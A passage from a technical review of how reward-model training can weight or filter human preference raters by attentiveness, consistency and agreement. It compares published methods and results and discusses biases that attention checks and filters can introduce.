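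In principle, comparisons among three responses can separate the two explanations, because in the Bradley-Terry model the score difference between A and C equals the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. If every label is attentive, A should beat C 69.2% of the time. If half the labels are guesses, the figure is 67.2%. Even with the first two rates known exactly, this gap would be twice the standard error only after more than 2,000 labels comparing A with C. Preference datasets usually have only a few labels for each pair, so a company would have to pool very weak evidence from many pairs.

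Crowd-BT and the temperature model can also rank the items in reverse, because the fit is just as good if we reverse all the scores and assume that every rater reports the opposite of their preference. The algorithm therefore has to start from the assumption that most raters are better than chance. Chen and colleagues normally start with β = 1 for everyone. In a simulation where raters were right only a third of the time on average, this starting point gave 11% accuracy in ordering the items, while starting from each rater's results on five gold questions gave 90%.

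### Raters with only a few comparisons

Suppose a new rater judges five pairs, and the reward model gives one response in each pair an 80% chance of being chosen. The rater picks the likelier response twice. The q that best fits these choices is zero, which would remove the rater's labels from training. But a fully attentive rater would pick the likelier response at most twice about 6% of the time, so in a large workforce many careful new raters would have their labels removed by chance.

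Shrinkage reduces this problem by pulling an estimate towards the average for all raters, with a stronger pull when there is less data. Aczel and colleagues do this with a prior that works like ten extra comparisons, nine of them attentive. If a rater has made n comparisons, the updated estimate is

q = (sum of the rater's γ values + 9) / (n + 10).

For the new rater, repeating this update gives a q of 0.87. If the rater went on to make 50 comparisons and still picked only 40% of the favorites, q would fall to 0.49. That is still high for someone who does worse than chance, so the strength of the prior matters. Aczel and colleagues chose their prior in advance. Cai and Li estimate the distribution of attentiveness from all their users together, so the data determine the average and the amount of shrinkage.

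A prior should pull estimates of θ towards a realistic average for raters. Shejole and colleagues center theirs on θ = 0, which represents a rater who answers at random. If a rater has made only one comparison and chose a response with a one-point lead, θ is about 0.40 before rescaling, half the 0.8 at which all raters start. This prior keeps the calculation stable, but it gives raters who make few comparisons little influence, even if most of them are careful.

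The scores can need similar protection, because if a response wins its only comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item. A neural reward model needs this less, because it scores each response with parameters learned from many others.

### Attention evidence as a prior

A company could give each rater a different prior, setting the starting q from attention checks, response times and interface records, and then updating it with the rater's labels.

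Gold questions give the most direct estimate of q. If attentive raters always answer them correctly and the others guess, the expected share of correct answers is (1 + q)/2. A rater who gets eight out of ten right has an estimated q of 0.6. The standard error is about 0.25, so ten questions justify only a weak prior, which a few dozen ordinary comparisons could outweigh.

Other evidence can apply to single judgments. One simple option is a logistic regression,

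log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …,

where a differs between raters, and the x values describe one judgment. They might include the response time relative to the length of the text, whether the rater scrolled through both responses, and the result of the nearest check. The company could estimate the coefficients from gold questions. A rater whose attention varies would then get a different q at different times.

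This kind of evidence can keep careful raters' votes from losing most of their weight when they disagree with the reward model. In the earlier response-time example, an answer given after 20 seconds had a 20% chance of being careful, and one given after 30 seconds had a 90% chance. If the reward model gives A an 80% chance of being preferred, a vote for B gets a weight of 0.09 after 20 seconds and 0.78 after 30 seconds. Without evidence from outside the labels, the coin-flip model would discount both votes equally.

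Evidence of attention also helps determine the scale. If the user in Cai and Li's example were a paid rater who had answered a long series of gold questions correctly, the company could rule out an attentiveness of 20%. It could then conclude that the rater really prefers that model's responses about 60% of the time.

The evidence for the prior should come from outside the labels the model trains on. If a company bases q on agreement with the majority and then fits the coin-flip model to the same votes, it penalizes dissent twice. Related measures can cause a milder version of this problem. A rater who rushes answers quickly and fails more checks, so treating speed and failed checks as independent evidence would make the company too confident that the rater wasn't reading. Fitting the coefficients together largely avoids this.

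Published work contains parts of this approach. Chen and colleagues used five gold questions to set a prior on each rater's reliability in simulations of how to choose which rater to ask next, but their aim was to rank a fixed set of items. *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* used behavioral data to combine labels for search results. Luo and colleagues describe FA-DPO, which uses other information about a comparison to predict whether its label is reversed. Response times or check results could serve as that information, although the method's statistical guarantee holds only if its model of the errors is correct.

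Other researchers have data that could inform training weights but use it for other purposes. Liu and colleagues estimate effort from gold questions to decide raters' pay, and Kaufmann and colleagues treat response times as a sign of strong preferences. No published work appears to combine checks, response times and interface records into a prior on attentiveness when training a reward model. One likely reason is that few preference datasets include even one of these measures.

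## Does weighting raters improve the resulting models?

Most published experiments report that weighting raters improves the resulting model, usually by a few percentage points. But nearly all of them calculate the weights from agreement between raters or from how well each label fits the model's own predictions, and neither is direct evidence of attention. An improvement therefore shows that discounting unusual labels helped, but not that discounting inattentive raters helps.

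### Faces and reading passages

The simplest tests involve no language model. Shejole and colleagues' method, BoRaEM, uses the temperature model to learn a score for each item and a reliability for each rater at the same time. They tried it on two older datasets with objective right answers. In one, 4,091 crowdworkers made 250,249 judgments about which of two photographs showed the older person. In the other, 624 crowdworkers made 11,763 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read. The table gives the share of pairs that each method ranked correctly:

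| Method | Face ages | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all raters equal | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% |

On the face data, weighting raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, probably in part because the dataset's creators had already used gold questions (pairs with a large age gap) to remove spammers. On the passages, for which Shejole and colleagues list no such screening, accuracy rose by 1.6 points with BoRaEM and 2.0 with the older Crowd-BT. The datasets differ in many other ways, but it makes sense that weighting helps less once the worst raters have been removed.

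Shejole and colleagues also added simulated spammers to the face data, up to 44.4% of all raters. Some chose at random, some always chose the same side, and some reversed the right answer. As the share of spammers grew, the plain Bradley-Terry model became much less accurate while BoRaEM stayed fairly accurate, so weighting helped more when there were more spammers. But none of the spammers used a shortcut based on the items themselves, which would have been harder to detect.

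The advantage also depends on having enough data about each rater. In a simulation with 25,000 comparisons, the researchers increased the number of raters from 500 to 8,000, which cut the average from 50 comparisons per rater to about three. Every method became less accurate, and Crowd-BT's accuracy fell much faster than BoRaEM's. These simulations favored weighting because half of the raters tended to choose the worse item. Unweighted methods did comparatively better when the researchers left such raters out.

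Chatbot data also has fewer comparisons per item, often only one per response. Each photograph or passage appeared in about 50 comparisons, so BoRaEM had a good estimate of its score to check raters against.

### Two tests with real raters of chatbot responses

Two studies weighted the raters in MultiPref, which identifies who gave each label. Both trained language models directly on the labels, as DPO does. DPO makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the model's starting point.

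*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates each rater's reliability during training, using Crowd-BT's formula. A label's weight is the probability that it is right, given the rater's record and the model's current prediction. If that probability falls close to zero, the label counts in favor of the other response. On MultiPref, this method raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B from 36.7% to 41.1%, and that of Mistral-7B from 28.8% to 31.8%. These win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-4 model. They are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

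Huang and colleagues tested Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which first applies the Dawid-Skene algorithm to the votes and drops any pair that comes out as a tie. It then applies the consistency weights described earlier, which are loss weights that shrink when reliable raters disagree.

The researchers added RGPO to DPO and to two related methods with different loss functions, SimPO and IPO. They used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, again corrected for length, and on Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult prompts. Each cell gives the win rate in percent without and then with RGPO:

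| Dataset and method | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 74.4 |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
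| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO improved 22 of these 24 results. Most gains were between one and three points. Huang and colleagues found only four of the twelve changes on Arena-Hard statistically significant, three of them with SimPO.

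The largest gains only partly reverse damage done by preference training. Training Llama on HelpSteer2 with SimPO cut its Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. RGPO brought it back to 26.1%, still far below where it started. Qwen with RGPO also ended lower, at 64.9% compared with 74.4% before preference training. For Arena-Hard performance, it would have been better not to train either model on the data.

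### Where RGPO's gains come from

Huang and colleagues tested the two steps separately, using Llama and DPO on MultiPref. They also tried a simpler filter, which removed judgments that the raters themselves had marked as unsure:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Consistency weights without reliability estimates | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates without consistency weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
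| Both steps | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| DPO without unsure judgments | 36.1% | 45.2% |

Weighting pairs by how much the raters agreed did about as well as plain DPO. Most of the improvement came from the reliability estimates, which changed the set of pairs that the model trained on. They raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%. Both DPO and RGPO leave ties out, so DPO trained on 9,177 pairs and RGPO on 7,424, or 19% fewer. (Training also became 19% faster. Huang and colleagues attribute this to cleaner data, but the smaller number of pairs is enough to explain it.)

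Part of the gain may therefore come from dropping contested pairs. If two raters prefer A and two prefer B, their votes are weak evidence of which response is better, even if all four were careful. To measure how much the reliability estimates add, we would need to compare RGPO with a version of DPO that drops the same number of contested pairs using plain vote counts. The filter for unsure judgments is not an adequate substitute because it removed only 4% of the judgments, though it achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard.

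That filter is the closest this study comes to using direct evidence about individual judgments. MultiPref's raters marked 1,419 of their 41,844 judgments as not confident and another 293 as random guesses. But a rater can be unsure after reading carefully, and someone who clicks without reading has little reason to admit it.

The HelpSteer2 results are another reason to doubt that RGPO works mainly by finding careless people. The dataset doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the first judgment listed for every pair as the work of one rater, the second as the work of another, and so on. Scoring patterns did differ between positions, so a judgment's position may contain some information about who was rating. But the first judgments of different pairs may come from different people, and the gains with DPO were still similar to those on MultiPref.

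In MultiPref, most of the raters with the lowest reliability scores had judged very few pairs, so their low scores were due more to limited data than to carelessness.

The size of the gain also depends on tuning. Huang and colleagues tried six values for the coefficient that controls how steeply weights rise with agreement. Arena-Hard win rates ranged from 44.3% to 46.6%, and the main results use the highest-scoring value, which beats plain DPO by 2.9 points. The average win rate across the six values is 45.3%, a gain of 1.6 points over plain DPO.

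Widening the range of weights removed the benefit. The main version weights an evenly split pair at 0.50 and a unanimous pair at 0.88. When the weights ran from 0 to 1, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell to 35.5%, about the same as plain DPO and worse than using the reliability estimates without weights. Huang and colleagues suggest that the lower weights weakened training as a whole, but adjusting the weights to average 1 gave only 36.4%, so this can't be the full explanation. Differences of a point or two may also be due to chance, since the published settings list a single random seed.

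### What the AI judges may miss

AI judges scored all of these chatbot results, and people may not agree with their scores. Chang and colleagues ran a small check on this in their study of mouse and gaze data. They trained one small language model on two sets of predicted preferences, one based on text alone and one that also used mouse and gaze data. An AI judge and crowdworkers scored the model's responses to 30 prompts from before and after training.

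The AI judge scored both trained versions an average of 0.47 points higher than before training. The crowdworkers scored the version that used mouse and gaze data 0.38 points higher, but the text-only version 0.41 points lower. Thirty prompts are too few to determine which judge was right, and the crowdworkers agreed only weakly with each other. Still, a gain of one or two points with an AI judge is not enough to show that people would prefer the model.

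The language models in these studies are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may be less affected by noisy labels, in which case weighting would improve them less.

### Tests with artificial errors

Other researchers deliberately add errors to the labels so they know which ones are wrong. Luo and colleagues tested their method, Reliability-Weighted DPO (RW-DPO), this way. RW-DPO gives less weight to labels that the model's predictions contradict.

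They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons, after reversing up to 30% of the labels at random. A reward model then judged its responses to 2,000 prompts against those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% means that the two were equally good. They ran the same test on PLC-DPO, another recent method for noisy labels:

| Labels reversed | DPO | RW-DPO | PLC-DPO |
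|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 53.7% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 54.0% |

With 30% of labels reversed, RW-DPO beat DPO by more than 20 points. Finding and discounting bad labels can't be essential to this gain, because PLC-DPO did just as well on average while spreading its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels. When 30% of the labels were wrong, they received 30% of PLC-DPO's corrections and 51% of RW-DPO's. Perhaps both methods help mainly by stopping the model from fitting any label too closely. That would also explain why both beat DPO when no labels had been reversed, although the original labels surely contained some errors too.

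Luo and colleagues also ran simpler simulations in which the true preferences were known exactly. These show how much the benefit depends on the kind of error. The table gives the angle between the estimated and true preferences, which determines how well the model ranks responses. Smaller is better, and the last column shows what the correct labels would have achieved:

| Labels reversed | DPO | RW-DPO | Correct labels |
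|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.383 | 0.378 | 0.150 |
| According to an irrelevant feature | 0.591 | 0.566 | 0.153 |
| Only on clear-cut pairs | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.078 |

When the labeling errors were on clear-cut pairs, RW-DPO removed about 80% of the damage. When they followed an irrelevant feature, as they would if raters took a shortcut, it removed only about 6%. The clear-cut case was also easier because it had fewer reversed labels. Still, the difference makes sense, because a model can detect a wrong label on an obvious pair, but if many labels share the same bias, it learns the bias and can't detect the errors.

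Cai and Li simulated inattentive raters rather than reversing labels. Each of 400 simulated users made 50 choices between a response from a 7-billion-parameter model and one from a 0.5-billion-parameter model. A reward model made the choice when the user was attentive, and otherwise the choice was a coin flip. They removed the 20% of users who chose the larger model's response least often, then used DPO to train a model on the remaining users' choices.

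The experiments covered two sets of prompts and two distributions of attentiveness. In all four combinations, the filter increased the trained model's win rate against its untrained version: from 63% to 67%, 58% to 64%, 67% to 73%, and 67% to 68%. A strict filter, which removed more users, worked better when users guessed about half the time, while a mild one worked better when most users were attentive.

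One of Cai and Li's experiments effectively includes a random control. When both responses came from the same model, a user's choices between them contained no information about attentiveness, so the filter removed 20% of users roughly at random. The win rate was 59% with or without the filter. Filtering users by their true attentiveness instead raised the win rate to 67%.

This eight-point gain is the best evidence so far that knowing which users pay attention could be valuable, but the simulation leaves out the hard cases. All attentive users had the same preferences as the reward model, so there were no unusual opinions for the filter to remove by mistake, and inattentive users clicked at random instead of taking shortcuts.

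Estimating reliability from labels alone may also be especially hard for comparisons, because they have only two answers. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that learns one reliability number per rater while fine-tuning a language model on noisy answers. The method ranked the raters correctly in all 15 tests. On four datasets with more than two answer options, it estimated the best rater's reliability as between 0.81 and 0.99, close to the true value of 0.9. On a dataset with two options, its estimate for the best rater was only 0.28.

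### Has anyone tested direct evidence of attention?

No published study appears to have compared a reward model trained with all raters weighted equally to one trained with raters weighted by attention checks, response times or interface records. A few studies have come close, but Liu and colleagues' experiment with gold questions didn't train a model on the raters' labels, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used attention checks only as one part of cleaning its data.

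Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models with human response times, but they used the times to measure how strong a rater's preference was, not how careless the rater was. Their experiment is still a good template for testing weights, because it included a random order as a control and repeated each version 30 times.

On MultiPref's test set, the control reward model, trained with a random order, was more accurate than the standard Bradley-Terry model. Without this control, the researchers could have mistaken a side effect of their training method for evidence that the times were informative. On the separate RewardBench 2 test, using raters' stated preference strengths added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

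The main obstacle to a direct test is the lack of response-time data, although Echenique and colleagues point out that recording it would take very little work. Companies that collect their own comparisons could run the test now.

### An experiment that would settle it

A company would start by collecting comparisons from ordinary raters, with gold questions mixed in and a record of response times and scrolling. It would use this evidence to calculate a weight for each judgment, without looking at whether the rater agreed with anyone else on the ordinary pairs. It would then train several reward models that differ only in how they use the labels:

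| Version | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | Whether weighting is better than the usual approach |
| Weights from evidence of attention | The method itself |
| The same weights, shuffled among raters | Whether any uneven weighting has the same effect |
| Weights from agreement | Whether evidence of attention adds anything to agreement |

If the company filters judgments instead of weighting them, the control should remove the same number at random. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes an AI model for judging other models' answers, compared data selected by a reward model with random samples of the same size, such as 20,000 examples each. Selection greatly improved some datasets but made less difference to others, so a test of attention weights should use more than one dataset.

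The weighted and equal-weight models should also have the same budget. If a tenth of 100,000 paid tasks are gold questions, the weighted model has 90,000 ordinary comparisons. The equal-weight model doesn't need gold questions, so it should get 100,000. Otherwise the test would ignore the main cost of collecting evidence of attentiveness.

The company would then need independent, careful raters to judge a separate set of pairs. It could pay them by the hour, give them time to check facts, and choose them for their knowledge and care instead of their agreement with others. Their disagreements should stay in the test set, because removing them would favor models that learn the majority's taste. The set should include close pairs and pairs in which the shorter response is better, because shortcuts do the most harm there. The same raters could also compare responses from language models trained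 with each reward model, so the result wouldn't depend on an AI judge.

Weighting raters may improve the resulting models only slightly. In an experiment described earlier, replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered a reward model's RewardBench score by about four points, so even perfect weights could recover only about that much from similar data. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) is another reason to expect a small gain. It estimated which training comparisons most harmed a reward model and removed them. This worked better than removing comparisons at random when it removed 10% of the data, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy over training on all the data.

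Detecting small differences requires a large test set. Suppose two reward models rank 11% of the test pairs differently, as Wu's did after 10% of the labels were reversed. The company would then need about 1,000 test pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in accuracy, and about 8,600 for a one-point difference. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong or reflect a minority taste, it would need 2.8 times as many pairs in each case. The company should also train each version several times, since results can differ between runs by chance.

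Before paying for all this, the company could run a much cheaper check. It could take 200 pairs on which a rater who seemed attentive disagreed with one who seemed inattentive, and ask careful raters to choose between the responses. If the original raters had been equally attentive, the careful raters would side with each about half the time. If the second rater had been clicking at random, the careful raters would side with the first about as often as attentive raters normally agree, perhaps 73% of the time. With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, small enough to distinguish these cases easily. A result near 50% would mean that the evidence doesn't help identify bad labels, so there would be little point in using it to train models.

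## Does weighting by attentiveness create new biases?

Weighting by attentiveness can create new biases if careful people in one group fail the attention checks more often than careful people in another, and the two groups prefer different responses.

Suppose group M makes up 60% of raters and prefers response A to response B 70% of the time. Group N makes up the other 40% and prefers A 15% of the time. Everyone reads both responses. A gets 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 15% = 48% of the votes, so B wins with 52%.

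The company then gives everyone an attention check. All the raters are equally attentive, but 90% of group M pass and only 60% of group N, perhaps because the check contains an idiom that many in group N don't know. If the company drops everyone who failed, M's share of the raters rises from 60% to 69%, and A wins with

(0.54 × 70% + 0.24 × 15%) / 0.78 = 53%.

Nobody changed their mind, and the filter removed no careless votes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A goes from trailing by 0.08 to leading by 0.12, and reinforcement learning can magnify even a gap this small.

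A smaller difference in pass rates could also put A ahead of B. If M's pass rate is 90%, A overtakes B once N's falls below 77%. A less contested pair would need a wider gap, and no gap would change the winner if the groups had the same tastes.

### Who fails attention checks

According to *The science of attention checks*, a guide from the survey vendor SurveyEngine, Anduiza and Galais found in 2016 that people who failed an instructional manipulation check were younger, less educated and less interested in the survey's topic than those who passed. Those who failed also resembled the general population more closely. Dropping them would therefore have made the sample less representative, even if they had all skimmed.

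Age and education could affect how much detail or jargon people want from a chatbot, and education is already known to matter for some judgments about safety. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer each of 150 prompts. More educated, male and liberal raters gave lower harm ratings, while people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones. Personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. Still, a check that favors educated raters would probably make the average rating slightly more permissive.

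Some apparent differences between groups may come from careless answers to the demographic questions. Suppose 5% of attentive raters have a disability, and 10% of all raters click at random, including on a yes-or-no question about disability. Then 4.5% of all raters truthfully say yes and another 5% say yes by chance. More than half of the people who report a disability are random clickers, so disabled raters would appear to fail checks far more often, even if disability made no difference. Vendors' verified records would be safer to use for this comparison than answers from the same session.

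Other differences are probably real but have little to do with carelessness. A person with dyslexia may misread one word of an instruction, and someone working in a second language may miss a negation. There is little evidence about how often this happens among people who judge chatbot responses.

A rule that removes people after several failures can magnify a small difference in difficulty. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes how the team behind the Community Alignment dataset screened its raters. In the training phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests, and the team removed anyone who failed two or more. Using this rule and other quality checks, the team removed over 350 people.

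Suppose each rater takes ten such tests and is removed for failing at least two. An attentive native speaker who misses 5% of them has a 9% chance of being removed, while an equally attentive second-language reader who misses 10% has a 26% chance. The Community Alignment team organized its raters into queues of 500 people from a single country and language and checked quality at that level too, so it could have noticed if one language had unusually many failures.

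### When the responses affect who passes

The timing of a check can also create bias. In a typical survey experiment, a researcher randomly assigns people to read one of two texts, which makes the two groups alike on average, and then compares their opinions. Afterwards, the researcher asks what the text was about, which is called a manipulation check. If the researcher drops everyone who answers wrongly, the remaining groups may no longer be alike, because the text influenced who passed. Statisticians call this post-treatment bias.

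Suppose half the participants are given an invented article about an economic boom and half are given one about a slump. In each group, 60% read the article, and the rest skim it and answer the attention check according to what they already believe about the economy. Half of the readers and half of the skimmers are pessimists, and the others are optimists. A skimming pessimist passes only after the slump article, and a skimming optimist only after the boom article. Pessimists then make up 62.5% of those who pass in the slump group and 37.5% in the boom group. Those who pass in the slump group will sound gloomier about the economy even if neither article changed anyone's mind.

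Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) show in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that this common practice can cause serious bias. They argue that researchers should learn what they can from the data without discarding anyone.

A similar problem arises in most preference datasets, even without two randomly assigned groups, whenever the responses influence the measure of attention. Response times, scrolling and comprehension questions about the responses all have this weakness. Suppose A is long and B is short. Fifty raters like detail, read everything and choose A. Another fifty like brevity and choose B, and thirty of them stop halfway through A because they can already tell it's too long. The vote is tied. If the company drops everyone who didn't reach the end of both responses, A wins 50 of the remaining 70 votes, or 71%. Because the filter removed many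 of the raters who prefer short responses, the reward model would learn that people prefer long ones.

Agreement with other raters is even more exposed to this problem, because the rater's own vote determines the score.

One way to avoid the problem is to measure attention before raters see the material. *Analyze the Attentive and Bypass Bias* proposes "mock vignette checks", in which everyone reads the same short passage about a policy and answers factual questions about it before the experiment begins. In repeats of several experiments with national samples, people who did well on these checks responded more strongly to the experimental material. Adding the checks didn't significantly change the results, and performance on them was largely unrelated to politics or demographics.

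A company could use a similar passage at the start of each batch of comparisons. The next pair couldn't influence the result, though an earlier batch might if it had tired or upset the rater. A rater who passes at nine in the morning may have stopped reading by noon, so the company would have to repeat the check at fixed times. It would also have to test the passage on its own raters, who may know the language less well than most people answering a national survey.

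### How Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency

Self-consistency might seem fairer than agreement because it compares raters only with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues tested how leaving out inconsistent raters affects a dataset's conclusions. They used PRISM, the source of the repeated greeting ratings, and Li and colleagues' PluriHarms dataset.

They first used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

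These rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In about half the pairs, the two responses therefore differed at least slightly, and the rater may have had a good reason to score them differently. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, most of which are probably different models' responses to the same prompt.

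In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers examined seven pairs of similar prompts. In the three pairs they judged equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be more harmful, but in 7.9% of the ratings the other prompt scored more than 15 points higher.

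A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent and which prompts were worse. Some of those decisions are debatable. One of the two reactor prompts received an average of 79.6 and the other 64.7, so many raters evidently saw a difference between them. (In a small follow-up survey, about 13% of participants gave inconsistent ratings to equivalent prompts, but with 15 participants that means two people.)

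To score each rater, Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. Three language models labeled each prompt, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For every theme in which a person had rated at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same person's ratings.

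The random sets contain as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. A low ratio means the person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme, which the paper treats as a sign of stable preferences. Most raters had an average ratio below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters.

### What filtering did to the harm ratings

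The more consistent half of the raters rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Across all raters, the correlation between the inconsistency ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise, and that treating all raters equally gives too much influence to unstable, permissive judgments.

The paper describes filtering as shifting the average rating by 13 points, but that is the difference between the two halves' averages. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

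The researchers also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and calling the prompt harmful if at least three rated it above 50. They compared panels drawn from all raters, from the more consistent half, and from the less consistent half. According to the main text, filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority judgment on 18.6% of prompts.

The appendix gives a smaller effect than the headline figure. Using only the more consistent raters flipped 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent raters flipped 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to combine the effects of two opposite filters. The conclusion describes the filter as removing only the most inconsistent raters, but the simulations removed half of the raters.

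Some prompts would also have flipped if the researchers had removed half of the raters at random. If 53 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, a random half of the 100 would have the opposite majority about a fifth of the time. PluriHarms contains many close calls because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues report no comparison with random removal, so we can't tell how many of the 17 flips were due to consistency. But random removal is very unlikely to explain the 13-point gap.

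### Are the consistent raters right?

A flipped judgment shows that two groups of raters disagree, but it doesn't show which group is right. Someone who rated every prompt 100 would be perfectly consistent on any repeated item, and including that person would raise the average harm rating. (The inconsistency ratio itself would be undefined for this rater, since the random sets would also have a variance of zero.)

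A less extreme version of this could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. PluriHarms contains prompts that range from harmless to dangerous, so a rater who notices the differences has to give varied ratings within a theme. Consider two people who rate five prompts about self-harm and five harmless prompts:

| Rater | Self-harm prompts | Harmless prompts | Inconsistency ratio |
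|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90, 95, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 5, 5, 10 | 0.01 |
| Lenient | 30, 50, 70, 85, 100 | 0, 0, 5, 5, 10 | 0.53 |

Neither rater contradicts the other about which prompts are worse, and the lenient one makes finer distinctions. The strict rater has a much lower ratio only because the scale stops at 100. If a company dropped the less consistent rater, it would lose the one who is better at telling a worried question from a dangerous request.

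The strict raters may still be right about some prompts. Perhaps they recognized dangerous requests that others missed because of innocent wording. To find out, the researchers could ask specialists to judge the 17 flipped prompts without seeing the earlier ratings. If the specialists mostly sided with the consistent raters, the filter would look much more useful. Specialists can estimate how dangerous some information is, but prompts that involve contested values may have no right answer.

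Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistent ratings are not necessarily valid, since people can consistently apply an unusual interpretation of the question. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass any test that uses repeated items.

### Demographics and inattention in PluriHarms

Filtering by consistency would be especially worrying if it removed some groups more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that none of the traits they tested, including race, gender, age, education, income and politics, strongly predicted the inconsistency ratio among 97 raters. Differences between topics accounted for about half of the unexplained variation, while stable differences between raters accounted for only about 11%. A single consistency score for each rater therefore misses most of this variation.

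With only 97 raters, however, the study could have missed differences that matter for a filter. The largest estimated demographic difference was that women's ratios were 0.044 higher than men's. That gap is small in absolute terms and could be chance, but it is about half the standard deviation between raters. If it were real and the sample had equal numbers of men and women, dropping the less consistent half of raters would keep roughly 59% of the men and 41% of the women.

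Gender can't explain why the consistent raters were stricter. Li and colleagues found that men gave lower harm ratings than women, so a filter that kept more men should have lowered the average.

Inattention could also explain the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that it persists among people who pass attention checks, and PluriHarms gives this some support. In that study, Li and colleagues excluded 8 of 108 people for failing at least one of three attention checks, which told them to give a rating within a stated range. The remaining 100 gave average ratings of 92 to three clearly harmful prompts and 7 to three clearly harmless ones.

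But three checks can't rule out occasional skimming. If each check accepts any rating from 40 to 60, someone who reads 60% of the prompts and picks a number at random for the rest would pass all three about a third of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the inconsistency depends on the wording and type of content, but a person who looks only for alarming words would also react strongly to small changes in phrasing. They themselves suggest that one PRISM rater hadn't read a response that merely repeated the prompt, since this person gave it 47 points once and 1 another time.

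Ghafouri and colleagues studied only the ratings and didn't train a reward model on the filtered data. They say that whether filtering or weighting would improve a reward model "remains an open empirical question".

### Equal weights are also a choice

Counting every label equally isn't neutral either. If 10% of raters spend thirty seconds on each comparison, the rest spend two minutes, and everyone works the same hours, the raters who rush produce 31% of the labels, so equal weighting gives each of them four times the influence of a careful rater.

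Careless judgments are also biased. Besides choosing by length or position, people who skim may rely on stereotypes, for instance by judging a description of an immigrant mainly by the person's nationality. A company that keeps these judgments for the sake of fairness could train a less fair model.

We can see the difficulty by returning to groups M and N. The pass rates are still 90% and 60%, but the people who failed may or may not have read the responses. If everyone had read them, A would have received 48% of the votes, so that is the result the company wants to recover. The table shows A's share under different policies:

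| Policy | Those who failed had read | Those who failed flipped coins | Those who failed chose the longer response, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 48% | 52% | 63% |
| Half weight for those who failed | 50% | 53% | 59% |
| Drop those who failed | 53% | 53% | 53% |
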